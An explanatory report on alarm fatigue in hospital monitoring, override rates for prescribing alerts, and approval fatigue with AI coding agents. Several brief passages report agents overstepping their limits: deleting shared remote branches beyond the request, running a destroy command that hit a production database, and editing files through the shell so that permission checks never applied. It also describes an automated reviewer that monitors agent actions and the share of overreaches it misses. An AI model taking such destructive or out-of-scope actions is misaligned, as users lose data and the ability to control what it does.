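# Alarm fatigue and confirmation fatigue: when safety prompts stop protecting

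## What is a safety prompt, and when does it protect anyone?

A safety prompt is any signal that asks a person to notice a possible danger and respond to it. Hospitals use many of them. Bedside monitors sound an *alarm* when a heart rate or oxygen level crosses a limit, and prescribing software shows an *alert* when a doctor orders a dose that looks too high. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by running commands and changing files, have introduced the *approval request*, a question the user must answer before an action runs. Alarm fatigue is the decline in people's response when these signals are frequent and rarely matter. Researchers first described it in hospitals, and software developers now report something similar with agents.

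Pelter and Drew (2015), in *Harm From Alarm Fatigue*, describe a 54-year-old man who was being treated for a heart attack. Overnight, his monitor repeatedly raised an alarm for asystole, meaning that the heart has stopped. The nurse checked him several times and found him well, as did the doctor on duty. The alarms were false because the monitor was missing heartbeats whose electrical signal was too weak in the lead it used. The nurse and doctor then silenced all of his alarms. Nobody checked on him for about four hours, and when the nurse came to take his morning readings, he was dead. The cause remained unclear, but the staff suspected a fatal abnormal heart rhythm, which a working alarm might have caught.

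The prescribing case ended better. A hospital meant to send a man with epilepsy home on 500 mg of phenytoin once a day, but the ordering software filled in "three times daily" by default and the doctor did not notice. *Finding Fault With the Default Alert* (Baysari, 2013) reports that the software did raise a dose alert, which the doctor dismissed. The patient took the triple dose for two days, until his mother saw that he had trouble walking. Baysari attributes the dismissal partly to alert fatigue, but the doctor was also new to the software, and the dismissal alone doesn't show whether fatigue or inexperience was the cause.

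The clearest case for approval requests is an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Nothing dangerous could run, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects.

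In all three cases the signal appeared and the danger, real or staged, was present, but protection depended entirely on what a person did next. An alarm fails when the person does nothing, while an approval request holds the action back until somebody approves it, so it fails only when someone deliberately clicks yes.

### False alarms, overrides and fatigue

A *false alarm* reports a condition that is not there, as the asystole alarms did. A *non-actionable alarm* is any alarm that calls for no response. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) uses the term for both false alarms and true ones that do not warrant attention. Pelter and Drew give the example of a patient whose heart rate averages 135 on a monitor with its limit set at 130. Every alarm is accurate, but the nurse learns nothing new from it. A better sensor would remove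 false alarms, but only a better limit would help this nurse. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, the international standard for medical alarms also considers timing, and counts an alarm as actionable if it calls for intervention within a set time window to prevent or counteract a patient's decline.

To *override* an alert is to dismiss it and continue with the original order, whether or not that is the right decision. Baysari reports that physicians override up to 95% of alerts and that the decision is often entirely appropriate, because many alerts are valid but clinically irrelevant. An *inappropriate override* is one that expert reviewers judge to have been wrong after going back through the case.

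*Alarm fatigue* has no settled definition. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many gave a loose description or none. Their working definition combines sensory overload, emotional strain and a gradual loss of responsiveness. Only the loss of responsiveness directly affects protection, so a narrower definition is more useful here: a weaker or slower response after exposure to many alarms or alerts that did not matter. In clinical software, this is usually called alert fatigue. *Habituation*, a reduced response to a stimulus because it has been repeated, is one possible explanation among several.

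*Confirmation fatigue*, or approval fatigue, is the same decline in people who answer approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *Rubber-stamping* is the extreme case, in which people approve actions without examining them. An approval rate doesn't show whether either is happening. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Repeated approval may also reflect good judgment, since a user whose agent proposes only harmless commands should approve all of them.

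### The steps between a danger and a rescue

Protection needs a point of comparison. The standard for medical alarms supplies one in *A.1 General guidance*: an alarm system should make it more likely that the operator detects the condition and responds correctly than if there were no alarm signals. To pass that test, a prompt needs a whole chain of steps to succeed:

1. The danger triggers the prompt.
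2. The person notices it.
3. The person understands it.
4. The person can judge whether the danger is real.
5. The person can still stop the harm.

The chain condenses models from research on warnings. One of them, the communication–human information processing model, follows a warning from when it catches someone's attention to when that person complies. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C-HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* points out that the process can stop at any stage. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor adapted the model to computer security and added, among other things, the question of whether users can do what the warning requires. Cranor offers the framework as a checklist because people skip or repeat steps. Still, each added step is another point where the prompt can fail. If each of the five steps succeeds nine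 times in ten once the earlier ones have, the prompt works 59% of the time.

A safety prompt can fail to appear even when no one is fatigued. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes two patients who came to hospital with breathing machines that had no alarm. Both machines failed, and staff found out only because technicians watching the heart monitors saw abnormal rates. Similarly, the rules for when a coding agent must ask permission often cover its built-in tools for reading and editing files, but not the shell, the command line through which it can do the same things. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found this loophole in 77.

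Fatigue most obviously harms people by making them less likely to notice a prompt. They attend less to a signal they have met many times, and some switch it off. In another of the Pennsylvania cases, a nurse had silenced a patient's heart-monitor alarms, and a doctor found the patient unresponsive about 40 minutes after the nurse's last recorded assessment.

Someone who notices a prompt may still not understand it. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a request from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user had asked it to replace one word in one file. The request showed a dense line of shell code that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result, and it included an option never to ask again about that editing command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in production also show a raw command on a single line,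 which is the least informative format.

Judging a request is different from understanding it, because a person can understand every word and still lack the fact that decides it. The command `python3 setup.py` is short and familiar, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Alexey Grigorev, who teaches the infrastructure tool Terraform, describes a worse case in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* While setting up a new project, his agent had mistakenly created a batch of cloud resources. It had been deleting them one at a time, then proposed running `terraform destroy` to finish the job, and he agreed. He knew what the command does but not that the agent had meanwhile unpacked the records of his live system into the working folder, so the command now applied to his production database. He had switched off formal approval requests, but a formal prompt with the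 same words would have given him no more information.

Sometimes the missing fact is what the user meant. In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent started deleting branches on the shared remote server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. An action that goes beyond what the user asked for is an *overreach*. To spot one, the user has to know what the command does and compare that with the request.

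Finally, a prompt can protect someone only if the harm can still be prevented or undone and the person who receives the prompt is able to act on it. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the damage was recoverable, 40% described permanent loss. A leaked password cannot be made secret again, however quickly its owner reacts. The recipient may also lack the authority to act. Baysari and colleagues observed hospital doctors at work and found that the doctor who received an alert was often not the one who had chosen the drug.

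Fatigue can explain why a user misses a prompt, reads it carelessly or judges it hastily. It does not explain a missing alarm or a screen that fails to show what a command will do, and even a rested user would be helpless against either. Fatigue and poor prompts also make each other worse. User review played a part in 105 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically; in 31, the request did not show what the command would do. They conclude that excessive and uninformative requests together drive users to allow everything. The counts are consistent with that conclusion, but public complaints cannot show how often this happens among users who never had an accident.

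### Why an accurate detector is usually wrong

Much of the trouble starts with arithmetic rather than psychology. The *sensitivity* of a detector is the share of real dangers that set it off. Its *specificity* is the share of safe cases in which it stays silent. The *base rate* is how often the danger is present among all the cases checked. None of these is what a nurse or a programmer experiences, which is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of prompts that point to a real danger:

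PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top line counts true prompts, and the bottom line counts all prompts, true and false. For example, a detector might catch 99% of crises and fire in 5% of quiet periods (95% specificity). Over 100,000 periods, it would produce the following results.

| Base rate | Crises | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
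|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 4,500 | 68.8% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 4,950 | 16.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but the number of quiet periods in which it can raise a false alarm changes. When crises occur in 1% of periods, the nurse answers five false alarms for each true one, and at 0.1% about fifty. At a base rate of 1%, perfect sensitivity raises the PPV only from 16.7% to 16.8%, while cutting false alarms from 5% of quiet periods to 1% raises it to 50%.

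An agent that asks for approval before every command has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so its positive predictive value (PPV) equals the base rate of dangerous commands. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, 999 of every thousand requests are for safe commands. Even a fairly high PPV can overstate how useful a system's alarms are, because an alarm may be true and still require no response.

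### Why designers choose false alarms over misses

Most detectors compare a measurement or score with a limit, and moving the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A stricter limit on a heart monitor means fewer alarms, but *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* notes that it also alerts staff later in a patient's decline. Anthropic's *automated reviewer*, a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person, has the same tradeoff. Its quick first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of real overreaches. A slower second stage, which rechecked the actions the first had flagged, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

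Makers of medical devices strongly favor false alarms over misses. Pelter and Drew say that manufacturers set monitors to "err on the safe side", which gives a sensitivity close to 100% and a low specificity. This is reasonable for each device considered alone. If a miss does a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm, then sounding the alarm is the better choice whenever the chance of danger exceeds about one in a thousand, even though nearly all the alarms close to that threshold will be false. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient safety network, reports that developers have also been reluctant to remove alerts for fear of liability if a patient came to harm without a warning.

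The calculation leaves out how a false alarm affects the response to the next one. In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, the physician Robert Wachter says an unnecessary alert is dangerous because it makes people less likely to attend to a necessary one. In an invented example, a detector catches 95% of crises and staff respond to 90% of its alarms, so patients are protected in 85.5% of crises. If a looser limit raises detection to 99% but the extra false alarms lower the response rate to 80%, patients are protected in only 79.2%. Whether real staff respond this way is an empirical question, so a designer needs evidence before assuming that they always respond.

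The omission matters more when many designers make it separately. One device that fires falsely in 5% of quiet periods may be tolerable. Ten such devices, firing independently, produce at least one false alarm in 40% of quiet periods, and the same nurse hears them all. No manufacturer chose that rate, and none can reduce it much alone. The devices also don't share their measurements. Wachter describes a child in intensive care whose heart alarm goes off during toothbrushing because the monitor reads a pulse of 200. Another machine shows that the child's blood pressure hasn't changed, which rules out that reading.

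Extra prompts can also make a system look better protected than it is. At Wachter's own hospital, a doctor ordered a 39-fold overdose of a common antibiotic for a child. The software alerted the doctor and then the pharmacist, and each clicked past the warning. The two checks were less independent than they appeared, because both relied on people who spent their working days dismissing alerts from the same system.

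## How many hospital monitor alarms need a response, and how do staff react?

In March 2013, the nursing researcher Barbara Drew and her team recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, according to UCSF's *Hospital Logs Staggering 2.5 Million Alarms in Just a Month*.

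About 85% of those alarms were silent text messages on the monitor's screen, which Drew's team counted because nurses notice them and have to decide whether to respond. The other 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. At that rate, a patient's monitor sounds about every eight minutes, and a nurse with two such patients hears an alarm about every four minutes. Other hospitals may have far fewer. The MIMIC II database, an older set of intensive care records, shows 48 alarms per bed per day. Drew's team suspects that its patients were more heavily sedated and so moved less.

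The largest group, 854,901 alarms, was for premature ventricular contractions, which are early beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. When hospital monitoring began in the late 1960s, doctors thought these beats led to fatal rhythms and treated them with drugs, so manufacturers built alarms for them. In 1989 a large trial found more deaths among patients who took the drugs than among those who took a placebo. Hospitals stopped treating the beats, but monitors still have alarms for them. UCSF had set these alarms to make no sound.

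### How the UCSF team checked the alarms

Four nurse scientists judged whether 12,671 alarms at UCSF were true or false, covering only six types of audible alarm for abnormal heart rhythms. They could examine all seven of the monitor's electrical views of the heart, called leads, along with signals such as blood pressure. An asystole alarm counted as true if the patient's arterial pressure fell to near zero at the same moment, or if the medical record showed a cardiac arrest. It counted as false if a heartbeat was visible in any lead. Pairs of raters who judged the same 300 alarms agreed on 95% of them.

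| Alarm | What it reports | Number checked | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No heartbeat for 5–6 seconds | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic electrical activity with no distinct beats | 158 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Six or more beats in a row from the lower chambers, at 100 a minute or faster | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | The same, at 50–100 a minute | 4,361 | 94.8% |
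| Pause | No heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Three or more beats from the lower chambers, at 50 a minute or slower | 1,260 | 96.7% |
| All six | | 12,671 | 88.8% |

The team checked 1.1% of the 1,154,201 rhythm alarms recorded that month and found that 11,251 of those checked, or 88.8%, were false. The UCSF press release applies that rate to all the rhythm alarms, which would mean about a million false ones, but the checked alarms were not a random sample. About three-quarters of all the rhythm alarms were for premature beats, a type nobody checked. The monitors may have detected those beats correctly, in which case the alarms were true but still needed no response.

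A single patient also accounted for 5,725 of the checked alarms, or 45%. This patient's heartbeats produced a weak electrical signal in most leads, and the monitor kept missing them. Even if all of these alarms were false, about 80% of the alarms from other patients were false too, so the overall rate would have been high without this patient.

The study could not count dangers that the monitors missed. But all 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests that month came after several alarms, so the monitors seem to have been as sensitive as their makers intended.

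Poor electrode contact caused few of the false alarms, since only 9% came with a poor signal. More often, the software failed to use a good signal that was available. In 91% of the false asystole alarms that the team checked, a heartbeat was visible in at least one lead. Other false alarms came from patients with a pacemaker or a block in the heart's electrical conduction system. Both make normal beats look wide on the trace, and the software misclassified them as dangerous rhythms. The monitors had a setting for pacemakers, but staff had switched it on for only a third of the patients who needed it.

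The alarm settings caused excessive alarms even when the software was right. One patient, much like the one in Pelter and Drew's example, had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged just above the alarm limit. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the rhythm alarm, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. GE Healthcare, which made the monitors, paid for the study, but this is less of a concern because the results did not favor its product.

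### Why the share that needs a response varies

The number of true alarms that need a response depends heavily on how "needing a response" is defined. Of the 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms at UCSF, 502 (13%) were true. Treatment guidelines call for drugs only if the rhythm causes symptoms or lasts at least 30 seconds. One patient produced 334 of the true alarms, and an implanted device quickly ended each episode. Of the remaining 168, 12 lasted at least 30 seconds. If only those 12 count as actionable, they make up 0.3% of all the ventricular tachycardia alarms.

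A nurse can apply the stricter standard only after an episode is over. All 12 long episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died, but when the alarm starts, the nurse doesn't know whether the episode will last three seconds or end in cardiac arrest. An alarm can therefore be worth checking and still count as non-actionable afterward.

Christine Paine and colleagues compared results across hospitals in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*. They found 24 observational studies published between 1980 and early 2015.

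| Setting | Actionable alarms | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Adult intensive care | under 1% to 26% | 8 |
| Adult wards | 20% to 36% | 3 |
| Adult emergency department | 0.2% | 1 |
| Children's intensive care | 3% to 13% | 5 |
| Children's ward | 1% | 1 |
| Recovery room, adults and children | 17% | 1 |

The studies counted different alarms and judged them differently, so their figures don't show that adult wards have better alarms than intensive care units. The 36% comes from a study that counted only low-oxygen alarms, while the lowest intensive care figure, UCSF's 0.3%, covers only ventricular tachycardia. In some studies the nurse looking after the patient decided whether an alarm mattered, and in others experts reviewed video recordings. Often one person decided and nobody checked the result. Only four of the 24 studies met the reviewers' criteria for a lower risk of bias, and the studies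 differed so much that Paine and colleagues declined to calculate an average.

The review's discussion section puts the non-actionable share at 74% to 99%, but its own table includes a ward where 36% of alarms were actionable and so 64% were not. Another common figure, 85% to 99%, appears in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. The alert takes that figure from a 2011 publication by a medical device association. Most of the studies in the review fall in that range, but several from adult units lie outside it. The claim that most alarms need no response is well supported, but a precise percentage means little without a definition of "actionable" and a setting.

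Newer counts are larger but often less informative. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms from blood oxygen and pulse monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit. Because 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, the researchers infer that many were unwarranted. That is plausible, but duration is a weaker test than expert review, because an alarm may also stop quickly when a nurse steps in.

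### Do nurses slow down after many unimportant alarms?

If alarm fatigue builds up over a shift, a nurse who has just heard many unimportant alarms should be slower to answer the next one. Paine and colleagues found only two studies that compared nurses' exposure to alarms with their response times.

The first, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, studied low-oxygen alarms on an adult surgical ward. Nurses took an average of 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. Patients in between got the fastest response, at 42.3 seconds. Exposure to false alarms had no detectable effect on response time, which is unexpected if false alarms cause alarm fatigue.

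The second study gave the idea more support. Christopher Bonafide, a pediatrician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP), and his colleagues analyzed 210 hours of video with 5,070 alarms. In intensive care 13% of the alarms were actionable, and on the ward 1% were. In both places, nurses took longer to respond when there had been more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. But the study was observational. A patient who sets off many alarms may also give the nurse more to do, and a busy nurse responds more slowly without being less attentive. Nurses also have reason to expect that a child's next alarm will be harmless after repeated harmless ones.

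Bonafide's team then ran a larger video study on one children's unit, with 551 hours of recordings, 100 patients and 38 nurses. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 (about 0.4%) were actionable. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the median response time was 10.4 minutes after statistical adjustment, counting only alarms that sounded while the nurse was out of the room. Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, so the team's earlier result for the same time window did not hold up with more than twice as much video.

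The factors that predicted response time seem to reflect mostly sensible judgment. Nurses took a median of 1.2 minutes to answer alarms for lethal rhythms. They responded faster if the child had complex medical needs or had already had an alarm that required treatment. They were slower when family members were in the room, perhaps because the family could call for help. Nurses with more than two patients also took longer, with a median of 10.6 minutes compared with 3.5 for nurses with one patient. Bonafide and his colleagues suggest that nurses make a quick, intuitive estimate of how likely the alarm is to mean an emergency.

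The estimates seem to have been good. CHOP's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the hospital's own summary, reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average. But there were only 50 actionable alarms, and an average can hide one dangerous delay. Nurses who rely on experience are also most likely to misjudge an alarm when a real emergency looks just like a string of earlier false alarms, as may have happened with the heart attack patient whose nurse and doctor silenced his alarms.

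Two of the results could be signs of fatigue. CHOP reports that response times grew a little with each hour of a shift. Nurses with at least a year's experience took 8.8 minutes to respond, compared with 4.4 for newer nurses. The experienced nurses may have become less attentive after years of alarms, or learned which alarms they could safely leave. The two-hour window could not have detected either effect.

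A nurse who doesn't respond to an alarm may still be paying attention. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms in pediatric unit study* describes 61.3 hours of observation of nine nurses on a children's unit. The nurses chose not to respond to 67% of alarms, and the reason they gave most often was a reassuring situation, such as a medical team already in the room. Not responding was probably the right decision for many of those alarms, although the headline describes it as a failure.

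Recent data from emergency departments show a small slowdown as alarms become more frequent. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. On average, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds at the two larger hospitals and every two minutes at the rural one. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones. Both times rose with the number of alarms per hour, but the delay was mostly for low-severity alarms. The study estimated that 30 extra alarms an hour would add about six seconds for low-severity alarms and about a quarter of a second for high-severity ones. Confirming an alarm is not the same as going to the patient, so these times can't be compared directly with Bonafide's.

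### Silenced, widened and disabled alarms

Clinicians overwhelmed by noise may also turn down an alarm's volume, turn it off, or move its limits outside the range that is safe for the patient, according to The Joint Commission. Turning alarms off removes the warning for every later danger, whereas a nurse who ignores one alarm may still respond to the next.

Researchers have rarely measured how often this happens. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of intensive care nurses, found that 61.1% of their responses were "ineffective" before they received the manual. This meant that they silenced, ignored or deactivated the alarm without looking for its cause, or responded late. The category includes both late responses and disabled alarms, although disabling an alarm is far more dangerous. It would also include silencing a false alarm. The figure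 therefore shows how often nurses departed from good procedure, but it provides little information about harm.

Changes to alarm limits are even harder to interpret, because some of them are what the patient needs. The UCSF patient with 211 alarms an hour should have had a higher limit, and Drew's team found that nurses often left the standard settings in place whether or not they suited the patient. After the study, UCSF turned its accelerated ventricular rhythm alarms into silent messages, because guidelines recommend no treatment for that rhythm in hospital. If a tired nurse silenced a different alarm in the same way, a patient might die. A hospital that counts changed settings would have to look at each patient to know whether the change was appropriate.

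### What the reports of deaths can show

The most quoted figures on harm come from the 2013 alert, which covers 98 alarm-related events reported to the Joint Commission between January 2009 and June 2012. Of these, 80 ended in death, 13 in permanent loss of function and five in extra care or a longer stay.

Those numbers are right, but they are not a count of deaths from alarm fatigue. Someone had inappropriately turned off the alarm in 36 of the reports, the alarm system was absent or inadequate in 30, staff could not hear the alarm everywhere they needed to in 25, and the settings were wrong in 21. A report could list several of these factors. The alert names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor but gives no number for it.

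Hospitals report such events voluntarily, and according to a footnote to the alert, the reports don't support any conclusion about how often the events happen or whether they are becoming more common. A hospital is presumably more likely to report a death than a delay that did no harm, so the high share of deaths doesn't mean that four in five alarm failures are fatal. A separate database at the US Food and Drug Administration held 566 reports of alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010. The two totals can't be added, because the periods overlap and the same death could appear in both. In KFF Health News' *Got alarm fatigue?*, the Joint Commission's chief medical officer, McKee, says many events go unnoticed or unreported and nobody can say exactly how big the problem is.

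In the summer of 2010, a 60-year-old man was in intensive care with a head injury from a falling tree branch. His rising heart rate and falling blood oxygen both set off alarms, but staff responded only after about an hour, when a more urgent alarm signaled that he had stopped breathing. By then the lack of oxygen had caused irreversible brain damage, and several days later doctors took him off life support. The Joint Commission attributes his death to the delay, not to the original injury.

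The alarms, the delay and the brain damage are documented, but it is harder to establish that alarm fatigue caused the delay. After another hospital death that drew national attention in 2010, federal investigators found that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing the patient's low-heart-rate alarms. They took this as a sign of fatigue. They may have been right, but the alarms may also have been too quiet, or staff may have been in another room.

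### What hospitals must do now

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has set a safety goal on clinical alarms twice. It had the first in 2003 and 2004, and retired it in 2005 because it felt the issue had received enough attention. The deaths led it to set a second goal, which took effect in two stages, in 2014 and 2016. The Commission's *Alarm system safety* (2013) announced that goal. It also describes a 2012 survey in which 70% of respondents believed their alarms were effectively managed, although fewer than half had an organization-wide process for managing them.

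The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, require hospitals to identify their most important alarms, considering the risk to patients if nobody responds and whether each signal is needed or just adds to the noise. Hospitals must also have written policies on suitable alarm settings, who may disable an alarm or change its limits, and when they may do so. The policies must also cover how staff monitor and respond to alarms, and how they check that each one works and that people can detect it.

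Most of this repeats the 2013 wording, and The Joint Commission (2025) describes its wider revision for 2026 as introducing no new concepts. The goal doesn't set a maximum number of alarms, an acceptable share of false alarms or a response time. A hospital could write every policy the goal requires and still have monitors that sound 187 times a day at each bed. When the Joint Commission introduced the goal in 2013, it generally excluded the alerts that appear when doctors order drugs by computer.

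## How often do clinicians override prescribing alerts, and how often wrongly?

When a doctor signs a drug order, hospital software checks it against the patient's other medicines, recorded allergies, age and kidney function. An *interaction alert* appears if the software's drug database lists the new drug and one the patient already takes as a risky pair. The alert interrupts the doctor, who can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert and continue. Some systems also ask the doctor to pick a reason for overriding from a menu or type one in.

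Most US hospitals get their drug-interaction databases from a handful of suppliers, who often disagree about which interactions are serious. Two hospitals can therefore show different alerts for the same prescription.

### How often clinicians override interaction alerts

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), combined 16 studies and estimated a rate of 90% (confidence interval 85% to 95%).

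Part of that gap may come from how the average is calculated. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, lists the number of alerts and the number overridden for 29 studies. The average override rate is 81% if every study counts equally and 90% if every alert does. The second figure is higher because a single study of ten US sites supplied 3.1 million of the 4.0 million alerts, and clinicians at those sites overrode 91% of their alerts. The two meta-analyses may also have included different studies.

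Neither average is a good estimate for any one hospital. The 2024 meta-analysis reports an I² of 100%, meaning that practically all the variation between its studies reflects real differences rather than chance. The low end of the range is also uncertain, because Villa Zapata and colleagues appear to list the same 24,849 primary care alerts twice, from two papers, with 60% overridden in one and 55.4% in the other. The second figure matches the lowest rate that O'Sullivan and colleagues found.

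Override rates also vary by setting. In one of the 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department but 57% on general wards. Villa Zapata and colleagues add that studies may define an override differently, and that half of them collected data for less than a year.

*Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a Japanese hospital where doctors had to contact a pharmacist for a password, changed daily, to override an alert. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. Because overriding took this extra effort, these were presumably deliberate decisions rather than habit. But the study covered only 170 alerts over a year, and doctors who see an alert every few minutes may behave differently.

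### Why a high override rate can be correct

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes a review of the medical records behind 382 alerts, of which 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. Doctors could have correctly overridden the other 93%. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts in general are probably relevant more often.

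Many irrelevant alerts have mundane causes. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions at a teaching hospital, where doctors overrode 88.2%. About half the alerts concerned one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. Doctors often switch patients from one blood thinner to another, and software that looks back too far treats the old drug as current. The software also ignored test results that would have ruled out some dangers.

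Allergy records cause a similar problem. In a study of intensive care patients at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, doctors overrode 99 alerts warning that acetaminophen, a common painkiller, exactly matched a recorded allergy. Only ten of these alerts involved a recorded allergy to acetaminophen alone. The other records named a combination product, such as acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone, and the other ingredient may have caused the reaction.

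The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are harder to interpret. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. Their most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). Both can be appropriate, since many risky drug pairs are safe if somebody checks the patient's blood or heart. But choosing a reason from a menu doesn't show that anyone did the checking, or that the doctor read the alert first.

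Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that some reasons for overriding alerts passed responsibility to another person, who often could not see those reasons. Many other reasons described the alert as inaccurate.

### How often experts judge overrides to be wrong

In the Boston study, prescribers in six intensive care units overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts between July 2016 and April 2017. Two pharmacists independently reviewed 2,448 overrides, of types chosen for their frequency and potential harm, and judged 81.6% appropriate by criteria set in advance.

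| Alert type | Share overridden | Overrides reviewed | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 1,806 | 82.0% |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 303 | 87.5% |
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 277 | 83.4% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 41 | 43.9% |
| Risk to older patients | 2.3% | 21 | 14.3% |

The alerts about older patients were probably the most effective, even though they have the worst score in the last column. Prescribers followed nearly all of them, and most of the few overrides were wrong. A hospital that tracked only the share of inappropriate overrides would think these alerts were its least effective.

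The kidney-alert figures are misleading in the opposite direction, since the share of appropriate overrides rose largely because the alerts had become worse. In an earlier study at the same hospital, reviewers judged only 27% of kidney-alert overrides appropriate. At the time, the hospital used its own software, and staff had tailored the kidney alerts to be as specific as possible. In 2015 it moved to a commercial system, which produced about five times as many alerts overall. Half of the kidney-alert overrides in the later study concerned electrolytes such as potassium, which the old system had not flagged.

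Reviewers elsewhere have been much more critical of overrides. At a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts for allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs over three years. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate across all the alert types studied. The figure was 98% for duplicate drugs and 96.5% for allergies, but 26.4% for suggestions based on the patient's age and 2.2% for those based on kidney function.

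In primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that 68.2% of 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts were appropriate, even though the practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts. The researchers sampled only the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so the result may not hold for their colleagues. Of the inappropriate overrides, 28.5% put patients at risk of low blood pressure and 21.5% at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to excess serotonin.

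O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. That range reflects differences in the studies' methods at least as much as differences among doctors. At the teaching hospital with the blood thinner alerts, pharmacists recommended a change after 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. A pharmacist may let a questionable prescription stand if the patient is doing well, even though a researcher applying fixed criteria would count the override as inappropriate.

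PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* summarizes a study of about 16,000 interaction alerts at a hospital with a new ordering system. Clinicians overrode nearly 96% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 45.4% of those overrides appropriate. Most worrying, clinicians overrode 87% of the alerts for high-priority interactions, and reviewers judged only 0.5% of those overrides appropriate. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that clinicians are using good judgment.

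### Do wrong overrides lead to injuries?

Few studies have assessed what happened to patients. O'Sullivan and colleagues found five among the 44 they reviewed. The Boston study is among the most detailed, because separate reviewers looked for drug injuries without knowing whether the override had been judged appropriate.

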